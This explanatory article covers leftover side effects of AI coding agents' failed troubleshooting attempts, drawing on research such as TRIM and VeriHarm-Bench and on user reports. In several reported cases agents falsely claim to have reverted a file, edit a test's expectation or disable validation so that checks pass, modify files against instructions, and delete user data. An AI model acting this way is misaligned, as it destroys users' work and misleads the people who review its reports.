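# Leftover files and unintended changes from AI agents' failed troubleshooting attempts

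## How an agent troubleshoots and what it can leave behind

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a command line or a file editor, and reading the results. People now often ask agents to fix faults such as a failing test, a server that will not start, or a page that returns an error. Agents mostly troubleshoot by trial and error, and each attempt can change the machine. If an attempt fails and the agent tries something else, the edits, files, settings and running programs from the failed attempt can remain. Often nobody looks for them, because by then the fault is gone.

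Troubleshooting also accounts for many of the complaints about agents. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, screened 16,586 issues that users of AI coding tools had filed on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary, well-meant use. Over 65% of these failures occurred during bug fixing and setup or configuration. Because this is a share of complaints, it doesn't show how often agents fail at these tasks, and it may partly reflect what people use agents for.

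### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, which only produces text, and a harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls, applies permissions and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool call, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model for its next reply. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

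UT Austin's course slides *Coding agent fundamentals* point out that nothing changes on disk until the harness runs a tool. Every leftover therefore comes from a tool call. The trajectory, the ordered record of the agent's actions and the results it saw, contains that call even if the agent's final message to the user omits it.

Anthropic's documentation page *Agent loop* describes a short session (one run of an agent on a task, from the first prompt to the end). The task is to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code and the tests, edits the code, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent reports the fix. This case is simple because the first idea was right. On harder faults, the agent repeats the middle steps. Each repetition is an attempt, which is a group of changes that test one idea about the problem, ending with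 a check of whether it worked.

*Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state of the machine an agent works on, notes that this kind of search needs backtracking to keep the side effects of old plans from affecting later work. The basic loop has no backtracking step, so changes from a failed attempt remain unless the model requests calls to undo them or the user steps in.

The loop ends without a final inspection when the model stops calling tools, which in troubleshooting usually means that a check has passed. It can also end because the session has reached a cap on turns or spending, which can happen after the model makes a debugging change but before it removes it. In a long session, when the conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may not survive. The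 name of a scratch file from the first attempt could plausibly be lost the same way, and the model would then have trouble removing the file.

### Why the shell reaches further than the file editor

A typical harness offers the model two ways to change files. The file editor takes a path and new text, and changes only that file. The shell tool runs a command as if the user had typed it at the command line. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent can use the shell to run any command the user could, including package managers (programs that install other software), system utilities and scripts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six widely used harnesses and found that the built-in file tools cover a fixed set of operations, so agents use the shell for everything else.

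A program may do much more than the command that runs it mentions. Installing one package can download several others, run their setup scripts and write to folders that every project on the machine uses. Starting a server opens a network port and usually a log file. The same program can also have different effects depending on its arguments and surroundings, which is why Zhong and colleagues consider it unreliable to judge a command by its text. After the command runs, the model receives only what it printed, and a program can rewrite a hundred files without printing anything.

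Their survey covered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. This harm affected system files (15%) and the user's own files (14%), or consisted of leaked secrets (13%), which are not changes to the system. In 68% of the cases where a report recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People report disasters but rarely a stray log file, so these figures describe where serious harm occurs and can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary session leaves something behind.

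### An invented example: three attempts at a failing web service

Suppose a small web service produces monthly sales reports, and the page for one month returns an error. A test that requests this page fails, and the user asks an agent to fix the error.

The agent first suspects that the service cannot reach its database. It writes a script, `debug_db.py`, which opens a connection and records each step in `debug.log`. The log shows a healthy connection, but the test still fails.

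The agent next suspects that the database is responding too slowly. It raises the database timeout in `config.yaml` from 5 seconds to 60, installs a package that measures query speed, and reruns the test, which fails again.

On the third attempt the agent reads the error message more closely. The month had no sales, and the code divides by the number of sales to get an average. The agent changes one line in `report.py` so that the average is zero when there are no sales, and the test passes. The agent correctly tells the user that the report page now handles months without sales and that the test passes.

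| Part of the system | Before the session | After the session | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line in `report.py` | Divides by the number of sales | Gives zero when there are no sales | Needed change |
| `debug_db.py` | Absent | Present | Leftover of attempt 1 |
| `debug.log` | Absent | Present | Leftover of attempt 1 |
| Timeout in `config.yaml` | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | Leftover of attempt 2 |
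| Query-timing package | Absent | Present for every project on the machine | Leftover of attempt 2 |

A side effect is any change to the system that the task did not call for. A leftover is a side effect of a troubleshooting attempt that remains when the session ends. Here the task called for changing one line, and four other changes remain.

The four vary in seriousness. The script is just clutter, and so is the log, unless the script wrote its connection details there and left a database password in a plain text file. The package may conflict with a version that another project needs. The timeout is probably the worst of the four. The next time the database goes down, requests will hang for a minute instead of failing after five seconds, and whoever investigates will have no reason to connect that with a sales report someone repaired weeks earlier.

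A change is a leftover if the final fix doesn't need it, regardless of which attempt produced it. If the corrected line had used the new package, the package would be part of the repair, even though the agent installed it for a different reason. Identifying leftovers also requires a baseline, the earlier state to compare with the present one. The table can show that state in its "before" column only because the example is invented.

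### Five classes of leftover

Leftovers can be edits in the code, new files, changed settings and packages, running processes and locks, or resources in remote services.

An agent can leave lines from abandoned ideas in the code. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis et al., 2026) calls such lines CodeSlop if removing them wouldn't change what the fix does. The agent can also leave behind new files, including scripts, logs, backups and test data. *Cleanup & Hygiene*, SE-ML's practice guide for work with coding agents, lists temporary files among the usual residue, along with debug statements, commented-out code and unused imports.

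Changes to settings and packages alter how programs behave without changing the programs' code. In one case collected by Al Hasan and Biswas, a user told an agent to add new code without modifying anything that already existed. The agent modified a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. When the user objected, the agent claimed to have reverted the file and reported no remaining differences, but the changes were still there.

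Running processes are programs that an agent started and never stopped. A single prompt can start many. In the UT Austin slides, one small bug-fix request leads to six commands, each with its own process. Most processes end by themselves within seconds, but a test server keeps running until it is stopped. If the agent in the example had started a second copy of the web service to experiment on, that copy could still be running, and other programs couldn't use its memory or network port. A lock is a file or record that gives a program sole use of something. If the program stops before releasing the lock, other programs may wait indefinitely or refuse to start.

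Agents can leave behind resources in remote services, such as cloud servers, database records, support tickets and messages. These cost money or reach other people, and a harness cannot remove them by restoring its file copies. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database and needlessly duplicated application services and storage accounts. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30. Poor choices caused most of that cost, and the case may not have involved a failed attempt, but the duplicates show that unneeded resources can go unnoticed for months.

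*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) also measured a case close to troubleshooting in remote services. Some agents submit blocks of code that write to several services in turn. If a block fails halfway, the early writes have already taken effect when the agent rewrites the block and continues. The study examined recorded runs of ten models in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Of the 143 sampled runs with a confirmed half-finished block and an outcome that could be determined, 30 ended with harm from the agent's recovery still in place. Some agents had repeated a write that had already gone through, and others had made a write that was wrong the first time. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Trofimov and Novikov estimate the rate at 24.6%.

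### Wrong fixes and destroyed data

Leftovers are easy to confuse with wrong fixes, which are changes the agent presents as the solution although they do not solve the problem. For example, an agent might edit a test's expected result so that the faulty program passes. Zhong and colleagues found several reports of this. In principle, one can tell the two apart by removing the change and rerunning the check. If the check fails, the change was what made it pass, whether or not it solved the problem. If the check still passes, the change was probably a leftover. The categories overlap when an abandoned change hides the fault. For instance, a longer timeout might make an intermittent error rare enough for the check to pass, and the agent could then credit a later edit that did nothing.

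Destroying data differs from leaving something behind because cleanup can't undo it, and recovery needs a copy. Al Hasan and Biswas categorize destructive operations separately. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home folder, because an unquoted tilde in a shell command stands for that folder. Among the collected reports with known recoverability, 40% involved losses that could not be fully recovered.

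Leftovers and data loss also overlap, usually when an agent overwrites something. When the agent in the invented example replaced the 5 with a 60, it left the 60 behind and lost the 5, unless someone has a record of it. Failed attempts can also be purely destructive. One agent in the same survey tried to fix a missing header file and removed the entire set of build tools.

### What a passing test covers

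A test compares a few parts of the system with expected values. The test in the example requests one page and checks the reply. It gives the same result whether the timeout is 5 seconds or 60, and with or without the extra package. A passing test can rule out only the leftovers that break the behaviour it checks.

Concern about side effects is older than language-model agents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed negative side effects as a research problem and gave the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They argued that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to everything else in it.

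*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) runs two tests on the final state a coding agent leaves, one for the task and one for a particular kind of damage. In one task, the agent must write a script that appends `file2.txt` to `file1.txt`, renumbers the lines, and does not append the same content again on a second run. An agent can meet the last condition by emptying `file2.txt`. The task test checks only `file1.txt` and passes, so only the harm test can detect the damage.

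On average, the agents solved 95.1% of the benchmark's 150 tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the designated damage. To elicit this damage, Chen and colleagues used an automated search that reworded ordinary tasks until some agent passed the task test and also did the damage, and they kept the 150 best-rated results. The figures therefore don't measure how often agents do damage in everyday work, but they show that tasks built with weaker agents also lead strong agents to do damage, and that the task test doesn't detect it.

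*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the same gap using email, calendar and ticket tools. For each of 201 tasks, the benchmark lists the changes the user has authorised, adds a small allowance for bookkeeping, and counts every other successful change as collateral damage. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met their goal made at least one such change. This share is somewhat inflated because it includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the right response is to ask a question first and any run counts as having met the goal. Without those requests, the share falls to 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 2.2% to 6.4%. Neither benchmark separates the side effects of failed attempts from those of the attempt that worked.

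## Abandoned edits that stay in the finished code

Leftovers are easiest to measure in code. A coding agent's work usually ends in a patch, the set of lines added to and deleted from a program. Anyone can take lines out of a patch and rerun the tests, and Mathai and colleagues wrote a program, TRIM, that does this automatically. Their main example is a repair to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

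The agent, running in a research harness called SWE-agent, had to fix a memory leak. Its first two rounds of edits failed the test. In the third round it made three edits, and the test passed. By then the patch changed 21 lines in five places in one file, but the fix needed only three of those lines. All three came from one edit in the third round and matched the human developers' fix. The other 18 lines came from the two failed rounds and the other two edits in the third.

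The agent leaves those 18 lines in because its goal is a passing test, and the test passes with or without them. All 21 lines look equally important to whoever reviews the patch, so the reviewer has to work out what each one does and whether it affects the others.

### The definition of CodeSlop

Mathai and colleagues define the amount of removable material in a patch as

`CodeSlop(AP) = len(AP) − len(AP*)`

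Here `AP` is the agent's patch, `AP*` is the shortest patch made by deleting changes from `AP` that still does the task, and `len` counts a patch's added and deleted lines. For the kernel patch, CodeSlop is 21 − 3 = 18 lines.

The definition covers only code that can be deleted. If an agent writes a roundabout fix of 40 lines where three would do, and all 40 depend on each other, CodeSlop is zero. A tidy, well-documented function counts in full if the task doesn't need it. When or why the agent wrote a line doesn't matter. An unnecessary check that the agent deliberately put into its final fix counts the same as a remnant of a failed attempt, so a high CodeSlop figure doesn't by itself show that failed attempts were the cause.

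Finding `AP*` exactly is rarely practical. Changes depend on each other, so one can't judge them separately. Each change can stay or go, so a patch with *n* changes has 2^*n* possible versions. The kernel patch has 32 versions if each of its five places counts as one change, and about two million if each of its 21 lines does. Testing one version of the kernel takes about half an hour, so testing all two million in sequence would take roughly 120 years.

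### How TRIM shortens a patch

TRIM reduces the number of versions to test by using the trajectory, which shows which edits the agent made together.

1. TRIM replays the trajectory in order, including any undo operations, to find the edits that survive in the final patch. Apart from these edits it keeps only the test runs.
2. It groups the edits that the agent made between one test run and the next. Each group is roughly one attempt.
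3. Starting with the latest group, it removes one group at a time and reruns the tests. It accepts a removal only if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter. Otherwise it puts the group back.
4. It regroups the surviving edits by file and tries to remove all the edits to one file at a time, under the same rule.
5. It tries to remove each remaining edit on its own.

In the kernel example, the leak returns without the third group, so TRIM restores it. The test passes without the second group and without the first, so TRIM removes both. The remaining edits are all in one file, so the file step changes nothing. TRIM then removes two of the three remaining edits and keeps the one that fixes the leak. One pass takes seven test runs, or three and a half hours, while testing all 32 versions would take 16 hours.

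A single pass can miss unneeded edits. Suppose an early edit calls a helper function, a later edit defines it, and the task needs neither. TRIM first tries removing the definition, but this breaks the call, so it puts the definition back and then removes the call. The definition is now useless, but TRIM has already checked it. TRIM can catch such cases by repeating each step until it finds nothing more to remove. The result is one-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining edit would make a test fail.

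A one-minimal patch isn't necessarily the shortest possible patch. If one leftover edit doubles a number and another halves it, removing either alone breaks the program, although removing both would be harmless. TRIM finds such a pair only if it can remove a whole group or file that contains both. It also can't split an edit, so unneeded lines stay if the agent wrote them in the same edit as needed ones.

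In the worst case, repeating the steps raises the number of test runs from roughly the number of edits to the square of that number. The difference was small on patches from CrashFixer, a harness for repairing kernel crashes. The repeating version needed about 2,600 test runs and the single-pass version about 2,400, and they produced the same patch in 96.4% of cases.

### What TRIM removed

Mathai and colleagues first tested TRIM on successful repairs from four harnesses, drawn from Live-kBench, a set of 534 recent Linux kernel vulnerabilities. The models they name for these repairs include Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which predate current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Of the 433 repaired bugs, 140 had a patch made in a single edit, so TRIM had nothing to remove. The results below cover only the other 293 and therefore overstate the share for repairs in general.

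| Harness | Removed as whole attempts | Removed by the full procedure | Best result when an agent did the shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer | 16.4% | 32.9% | 10.5% |
| SWE-agent | 5.6% | 17.9% | 11.3% |
| OpenHands | 13.3% | 26.6% | 13.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 17.4% | 26.0% | 12.6% |

The full procedure shortened patches by 17.9% to 32.9%, which for CrashFixer came to 5.6 lines per bug. Removing whole attempts accounts for only part of this reduction, and for less than a third of it in SWE-agent's patches. Most of the removable lines in SWE-agent's patches, like the two spare edits in the kernel example, belonged to an attempt that also contained something the fix needed.

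Mathai and colleagues checked whether the shortened patches were still correct by rerunning the script that triggers each crash and having Gemini 3 Flash judge, by majority of nine votes, whether each patch was equivalent to the developers' fix. Before shortening, 20% to 23% of repairs met this standard. After shortening, the share was 0.9 percentage points higher for CrashFixer and up to 1.1 points lower for the other three. The researchers call the loss negligible. The largest drop, from 21.5% to 20.4% for OpenHands, is about a twentieth of the repairs that had met the standard, but a language model's verdicts may be too noisy for a difference this small to be meaningful.

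Mathai and colleagues also compared TRIM with Delta Debugging, a method that Andreas Zeller published in 1999 for finding which of many changes matter. It splits the changes into parts, tests what happens without some of them, and continues with smaller parts. They applied it to the blocks of changed lines in CrashFixer's patches, without using the trajectory. Delta Debugging removed 31.5% of patch length and TRIM removed 32.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Delta Debugging needed about 5,200 test runs, twice as many as TRIM, and up to 43 for a single bug, compared with at most 16 for TRIM. Using the trajectory therefore saves time but doesn't uncover noticeably more to remove. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) rule out Delta Debugging for large-scale program repair because it needs too many test runs, and TRIM still needs half as many.

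The other benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks drawn from reported issues in Python projects. Mathai and colleagues took 333 successful patches that SWE-agent had produced with Claude Sonnet 4, an even older model. TRIM used only the tests that the agent had written and run itself, and the benchmark's hidden tests then checked the result.

TRIM removed 20.0% of the changed lines in files that already existed, and 63.5% when new files are included. Of the lines removed in that larger count, 49.6% were in scripts for reproducing the fault, 35.8% in build and configuration files, and only 11.5% in program source. The scripts and the build and configuration files were part of the patch, unlike the scratch files that agents leave elsewhere on the machine. After trimming, eighteen patches were identical to the developers' own fix. TRIM reduced one of these, a patch for the mathematics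 library SymPy, from changes in three files to a single line.

Mathai and colleagues report that 99.1% of the patches (327 of 330) still passed the hidden tests after shortening. However, TRIM had left 237 of the 330 unchanged, so those could hardly have broken. Of the 93 patches it changed, three broke, or about 3%.

### Code that no test covers

TRIM deletes code that isn't needed to pass the tests. Suppose the agent repairing the monthly sales report had also added a check that rejects month 13. The test requests one valid month, so TRIM would remove the check and count it as CodeSlop, although the owner of the service might well want it.

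Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured how far tests can mislead in this way. They studied 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, running in the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI. Their employer, Microsoft, owns GitHub. They split 6,728 successful SWE-bench Verified patches into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. They did the same with the developers' own patches.

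Going by the tests alone, 33% of the code blocks in the developers' patches appeared unneeded. As a further check, a language model wrote short scripts that call the changed code, and the program's behaviour was compared with and without each block. Of the 432 seemingly unneeded developer blocks checked this way, 363 changed what the program did.

They then checked 3,559 blocks from agents' patches that were not needed to pass the tests. Removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 88.5% of cases, for example by making it raise or ignore an error on inputs close to the tested ones. In 35.5% of cases, the developers' version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the tests had missed something the developers wanted. In 44.6%, it behaved as if the block weren't there, which suggests that the agent had added something nobody asked for. Only 11.5% of the blocks made no difference that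 the scripts could detect. A tool that deletes all code not needed to pass the tests would often delete useful code, and most of the other code it deleted would also affect the program's behaviour.

Hidden tests are not available outside a benchmark, so Goel and colleagues also pruned 2,495 patches using only the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones. This removed 67.3% of the unneeded code blocks, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and 10.9% of the patches no longer solved their task. The procedure never removes a patch's only code block, so these failures must all be among the 1,027 patches with more than one block, about a quarter of which failed.

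That failure rate is far higher than TRIM's three in 93. The two trials used different models and tests. TRIM also checked each removal against all the tests the agent had run, whereas Goel and colleagues used a single test command from each session along with the project's tests. TRIM's low failure rate may not carry over to other agents and test suites, though the published figures don't show which of these differences matters.

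### Asking an agent to shorten the patch

A simpler approach is to ask an agent to remove what the fix doesn't need. Mathai and colleagues tried this with mini-SWE-agent running Gemini 3 Flash. They gave it patches from all four harnesses, the same tests TRIM received, and a budget of six hours and $5.60 per patch. Many of the patches came from other models, so the trial only partly measures how well agents shorten their own work.

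Between 3.8% and 44.9% of the results were invalid. In some the original crash came back, in others the patch touched the wrong files, and some patches had grown longer. The rate depended heavily on what the agent received:

- With only the final patch, 3.8% to 6.8% of the results were invalid, but the agent removed at most 5.5% of patch length.
- With only the trajectory, it removed 10.5% to 13.4%, and 25.5% to 44.9% of the results were invalid.
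- With both, 11.6% to 17.5% were invalid, and it removed 2.4% to 6.4%.

Each invalid result counts as no change in the reductions. TRIM removed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as the best of these settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers tried only on CrashFixer's patches, removed 8.9% to 9.9%.

Newer models remove leftover edits more safely but still miss most of them. Goel and colleagues showed 17 of their 18 models a finished patch, usually one the same model had written, and asked the model to justify every block of code and drop any it couldn't justify. The models saw only the patch and the issue, and couldn't run anything. Of the blocks they dropped, 65.7% were unneeded, by a standard that combined the tests with the behaviour scripts. They found only 35.5% of all the unneeded blocks, and their deletions broke 1.8% of the patches.

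Mathai and colleagues conclude that shortening a patch is a search problem and that having a model rewrite the patch is the wrong approach. Luo and colleagues' results count against the second claim. They trained a fairly small model, Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters, on 5,540 examples of long patches paired with shorter ones. Patches from four systems changed on average 242% more lines than the developers' patches before the model rewrote them, and 4% more afterwards. The number of solved tasks held steady or rose in almost every setting. When the researchers only prompted the more powerful Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite the patches, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks. Because a rewrite can repair a faulty patch as well as break a good one, a steady total doesn't mean that every good patch still worked.

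Asking for a small change at the outset has had mixed results. *Refine After Generation* also covers 28 repair systems, and those explicitly told to keep changes minimal produced patches about as oversized as those that weren't. But *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports that instructions to preserve existing code consistently reduced excess edits in a family of small open models. Those tests mostly involved single functions, where it is easier to tell which code doesn't need to change.

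### Where the removable code comes from

Mathai and colleagues attribute the surplus to abandoned ideas that pile up as the agent searches for a solution. The kernel patch and the whole attempts that TRIM could delete fit this account. Luo and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that repair systems that repeatedly revise a patch changed on average 406% more lines than the developers' patches did, compared with 96% more for systems that don't. But some of these extra lines are tests and scripts, and systems that solve more tasks also write larger patches, so repeated revision may not be the cause.

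Goel and colleagues traced each block of code to the last step that wrote any of it, and had GPT-6.1 Sol label the purpose of that step. Debugging steps, in which the agent explores the code, reproduces the fault or tests a hypothesis, wrote only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks (about 4%). Steps that wrote the fix accounted for 83%, and later revisions of the fix for 11%. Scratch scripts and debugging output almost never remained in a successful patch.

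This evidence suggests that agents add most unneeded code intentionally. *When Models Edit Too Much* reports that, among 530 working repairs that changed far more than necessary, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63.2% solved the task from scratch where a local correction would have been enough. Nearly a quarter added extras such as plotting.

Goel and colleagues' labels don't settle the matter, though. If an agent made an edit it believed was the solution, that step may well be labeled "fix" even if the edit failed and stayed in the code. A block written in a debugging step also counts as part of the fix if a fixing step later changed one line of it. A second model disagreed with about one in nine of the debugging labels in a sample, and no person checked them. The researchers had originally planned to count edits of every kind, which gives debugging steps a share of 25.7%, nearly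 all of it test code. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the switch to counting only program code.

The tasks differ as well. The newer models solved between 64% and 89% of SWE-bench Verified and seldom had to revise a fix, so there were few failed attempts that could leave code behind. Kernel crashes probably take more tries. Long searches may leave remnants of failed attempts and short ones mainly an overbuilt fix, but nobody has yet traced code blocks to the agent steps that wrote them on hard troubleshooting tasks with current models.

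How often scratch scripts end up in the patch also depends on the system. Luo and colleagues examined 28 systems and found that the number of successful patches with edits to tests or reproduction scripts ranged from 0 to 320 per system, with a median of seven. For SWE-agent, 136 of 168 successful patches had such edits with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10 of 312 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 43 of 333 with Claude Sonnet 4. Reproduction scripts made up half of what TRIM removed on SWE-bench Verified, but that result could be specific to one model in one harness.

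### Agents compared with developers

The kernel study has no figures for how much TRIM would remove from patches written by people, so the 17.9% to 32.9% it reports for agents' patches is not evidence that agents leave more behind than developers do.

Agents' patches are longer overall than developers' patches. The median system in Luo and colleagues' study changed 122% more lines than the developers did for the same tasks, and Goel and colleagues found a similar ratio of 2.33 to 1. But on SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits they counted were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. In program code alone, the median model changed 14% fewer lines than the developers.

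On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch and 14% of those in a developer's weren't needed to pass the benchmark's tests. (The developers' figure is lower here than the 33% above because half of their patches are a single block, which always counts as needed.) Adding the behaviour scripts lowers the figures to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers, reversing the order. This stricter comparison favours the developers, since their own patch determines which behaviour counts as required. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks, about a fifth of the code from each group wasn't needed to pass the tests, and the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

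The choice of model makes a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

Studies of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review, also have mixed results. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests differ clearly from people's in how many files they touch and how they divide the work into steps, but relatively little in the number of lines. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports no statistically significant difference in how much revision the two kinds needed.

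Reviewers seldom give size as a reason for rejecting a pull request. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*. Excessive size was the main reason for 1.5% of the 545 from agents and none of the 109 from people. At the agents' rate, only one or two of the human pull requests would have been rejected for size, so the difference could be chance. Reviewers gave no reason in 67.9% of cases, so many objections to bloated patches could have gone unstated.

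In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) tracked 12,343 functions that agents had added in 1,664 Python pull requests, all of which were eventually accepted. Only 2.6% of the functions were removed before acceptance, but three quarters of the pull requests were accepted without any revision. In the rest, 9.9% of the functions were removed. These figures are a rough measure of what reviewers take out, because some deletions had other causes, such as a change of plan, and the count excludes single lines and anything removed after acceptance.

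Watanabe and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o, now an old model, could predict from a function's code whether it would be deleted. It identified only 2.6% of the deleted functions. In one case, it predicted that a function would be kept because the code was readable and followed good practice, but the project had deleted it.

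## Files, settings and processes left outside the code change

A patch lists changes to one project's files, so it doesn't include a server left running, a changed setting in the user's home folder, or a temporary folder that has filled the disk. Deleting lines of code and rerunning the tests won't reveal these leftovers either.

There is less evidence on leftover files, settings and processes than on surplus code, and most of it consists of users' complaints. Many of the cases below come from Zhong and colleagues' published list of 290 reports, which describes each report in about a sentence. In several of these cases, the harness was at fault and the model had little to do with it.

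### Scratch files and full disks

To test an idea, an agent may write a script, save its output to a log, or copy a file before editing it. Deleting these files afterwards doesn't help the agent test its next idea, so the step is easy to skip. Files left behind can cause trouble later. Pytest, a common test runner for Python, looks for files whose names begin with `test_`, so it will load an abandoned `test_db.py` along with the project's real tests. A backup copy of a settings file still contains any password that was in the original, even after someone moves the password elsewhere.

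Commands that fail can also create files. In one report from Zhong and colleagues' list, the sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned the arguments of a nonexistent command into empty folders. In another, the coding agent Cline couldn't find the text it was supposed to replace, so it created an empty file named `f` and wrote to that. On Windows, Claude Code tried to discard a command's output in the Unix way and instead created files named `nul`. Windows reserves that name, so the files are very hard to delete, and they corrupted Git repositories and broke code editors.

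Agents also write documents that nobody asked for. One user had forbidden this and still got 1,489 lines of documentation. Such files can mislead an agent that reads them in a later session. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that relied on an eight-day-old notes file instead of checking the production code, concluded that the login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it. That notes file was a normal part of the project, but an abandoned note about a wrong theory could mislead an agent in the same way.

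Many systems empty their temporary folders at a restart or on a schedule, but scratch files can build up on a machine that runs for months without either. Claude Code used to write small files to the temporary folder to keep track of which folder it was working in, and it never deleted them. One user found more than 500 new ones a day.

Files that small take a long time to fill a disk, but a runaway log can do it within minutes. In one report, the part of the harness that collected a task's output began reading its own output file and adding what it read to the end. It wrote 696 gigabytes in 23 minutes. In another, automatic "yes" answers to a program produced an 851-gigabyte file. When the disk is full, programs unrelated to the agent also fail when they try to save data.

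### Packages and settings that every project uses

Agents install packages to test whether a missing or outdated one is causing the fault. Uninstalling a package later may not return the machine to its earlier state. Python's standard installer, pip, removes only the named package and leaves behind the dependencies installed with it. If the installation also upgraded an existing package, uninstalling doesn't restore the old version. Another project that depends on the old version may then break, possibly weeks later.

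Changes to settings in the user's home folder can also affect work outside the project. In one report, the agent in Cursor, a code editor, used `echo` to add text to `.zshrc`, a file the shell runs whenever a new terminal opens. Cursor didn't ask for permission because the user had already approved `echo` as a harmless command that only prints text. A mistake in this file may not show up until after the session, when the user opens a terminal to work on something else.

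An agent repairing a settings file can also destroy the settings already in it. While installing an MCP server, a program that gives agents additional tools, Cline corrupted the file that listed all such servers. It then deleted the file, and the user lost the configuration and access tokens for every server.

### Permissions and checks that stay loosened

When a command fails with a permission error, an agent can quickly test the cause by allowing all access. On Linux, `chmod -R 777` lets every account on the machine read and change every file in a folder. If the error persists, the agent has ruled out permissions as the cause, but the folder stays open. The excess access produces no error that would prompt anyone to investigate. The change is also awkward to undo because the command overwrites the old permissions without recording them.

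Agents switch off checks for the same reason. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that was supposed to fix mismatched data types but instead commented out the validation code that raised the errors and left notes to finish the work later. The disabled check was a wrong fix here. It would have been a leftover if the agent had then corrected the data types without switching the validation back on.

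Users also loosen settings. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes, which limit the files a command can reach, sometimes blocked test suites and builds. The harness would offer to rerun the command without the sandbox, and after repeated prompts some users turned the sandbox off entirely. A setting changed for one task then applies to all later ones. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

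Saved approvals are a less obvious example. Codex once asked to run a long script that replaced one word in a file, and offered to stop asking for approval of any command starting with `sed -i`. Such commands can edit any file the user can write to. A user of Google's Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" while the agent was installing packages. The agent then deleted the contents of the user's documents, downloads and desktop folders.

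Some leftover permissions are too strict. The Codex sandbox on Windows added rules that denied write access to project folders. Later attempts to write there failed, and users had to remove the rules by hand.

### Processes, ports and locks

A server runs until something stops it, so the agent has to start it in the background to continue working. The server keeps running after the tool call ends, and nothing in the conversation reminds the agent that it exists.

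A server left running from an earlier attempt can make a correct fix appear to fail. Suppose the agent changes the code and starts a second copy of the server while the first still holds the network port. Many development servers will then choose another port. If the test still sends its request to the old port, the first copy responds using the old code, so the agent abandons the fix and tries something else.

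Extra servers can also overload a machine. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, an agent noticed a process using 401% of a processor core, or about four full cores, and then launched several more servers in the background.

Restarting the machine ends these processes but doesn't remove lock files, which are stored on disk. Git, for example, creates a file named `index.lock` while it updates its list of changes for the next commit. If someone kills Git partway through, the file remains, and Git can't update the list again until someone deletes the file.

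A harness also stores its own records of a session, which can cause trouble after the session ends. *Cursor keeps re-writing many files in my project for no apparent reason*, a 2026 user post on Cursor's forum, describes a long agent session that left many files of a web project empty. The user restored them, but Cursor then rewrote the same 100 or so files every five minutes, even after a reboot. Some files were briefly empty during a rewrite, which crashed the development server, and a second copy of the server ran into a port conflict. The agent proposed several fixes that all failed before a tool that traces file writes showed that Cursor was the cause.

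Cursor's staff replied that this was a known fault. Edits from an agent session that the user has neither accepted nor rejected can remain stored, and Cursor may save all the affected files again when its window opens. In projects that don't use Git, these stored edits don't clear by themselves. Staff suspected that the window kept reloading, but the first log didn't confirm it.

One workaround in the report was to mark the files as immutable, which prevents any program from changing them. A log the user posted later shows Cursor failing to save project files for lack of permission, probably because of this mark. If so, the workaround was itself a leftover, and the user's own edits would also fail until someone removed the mark.

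### Half-finished migrations and incomplete outputs

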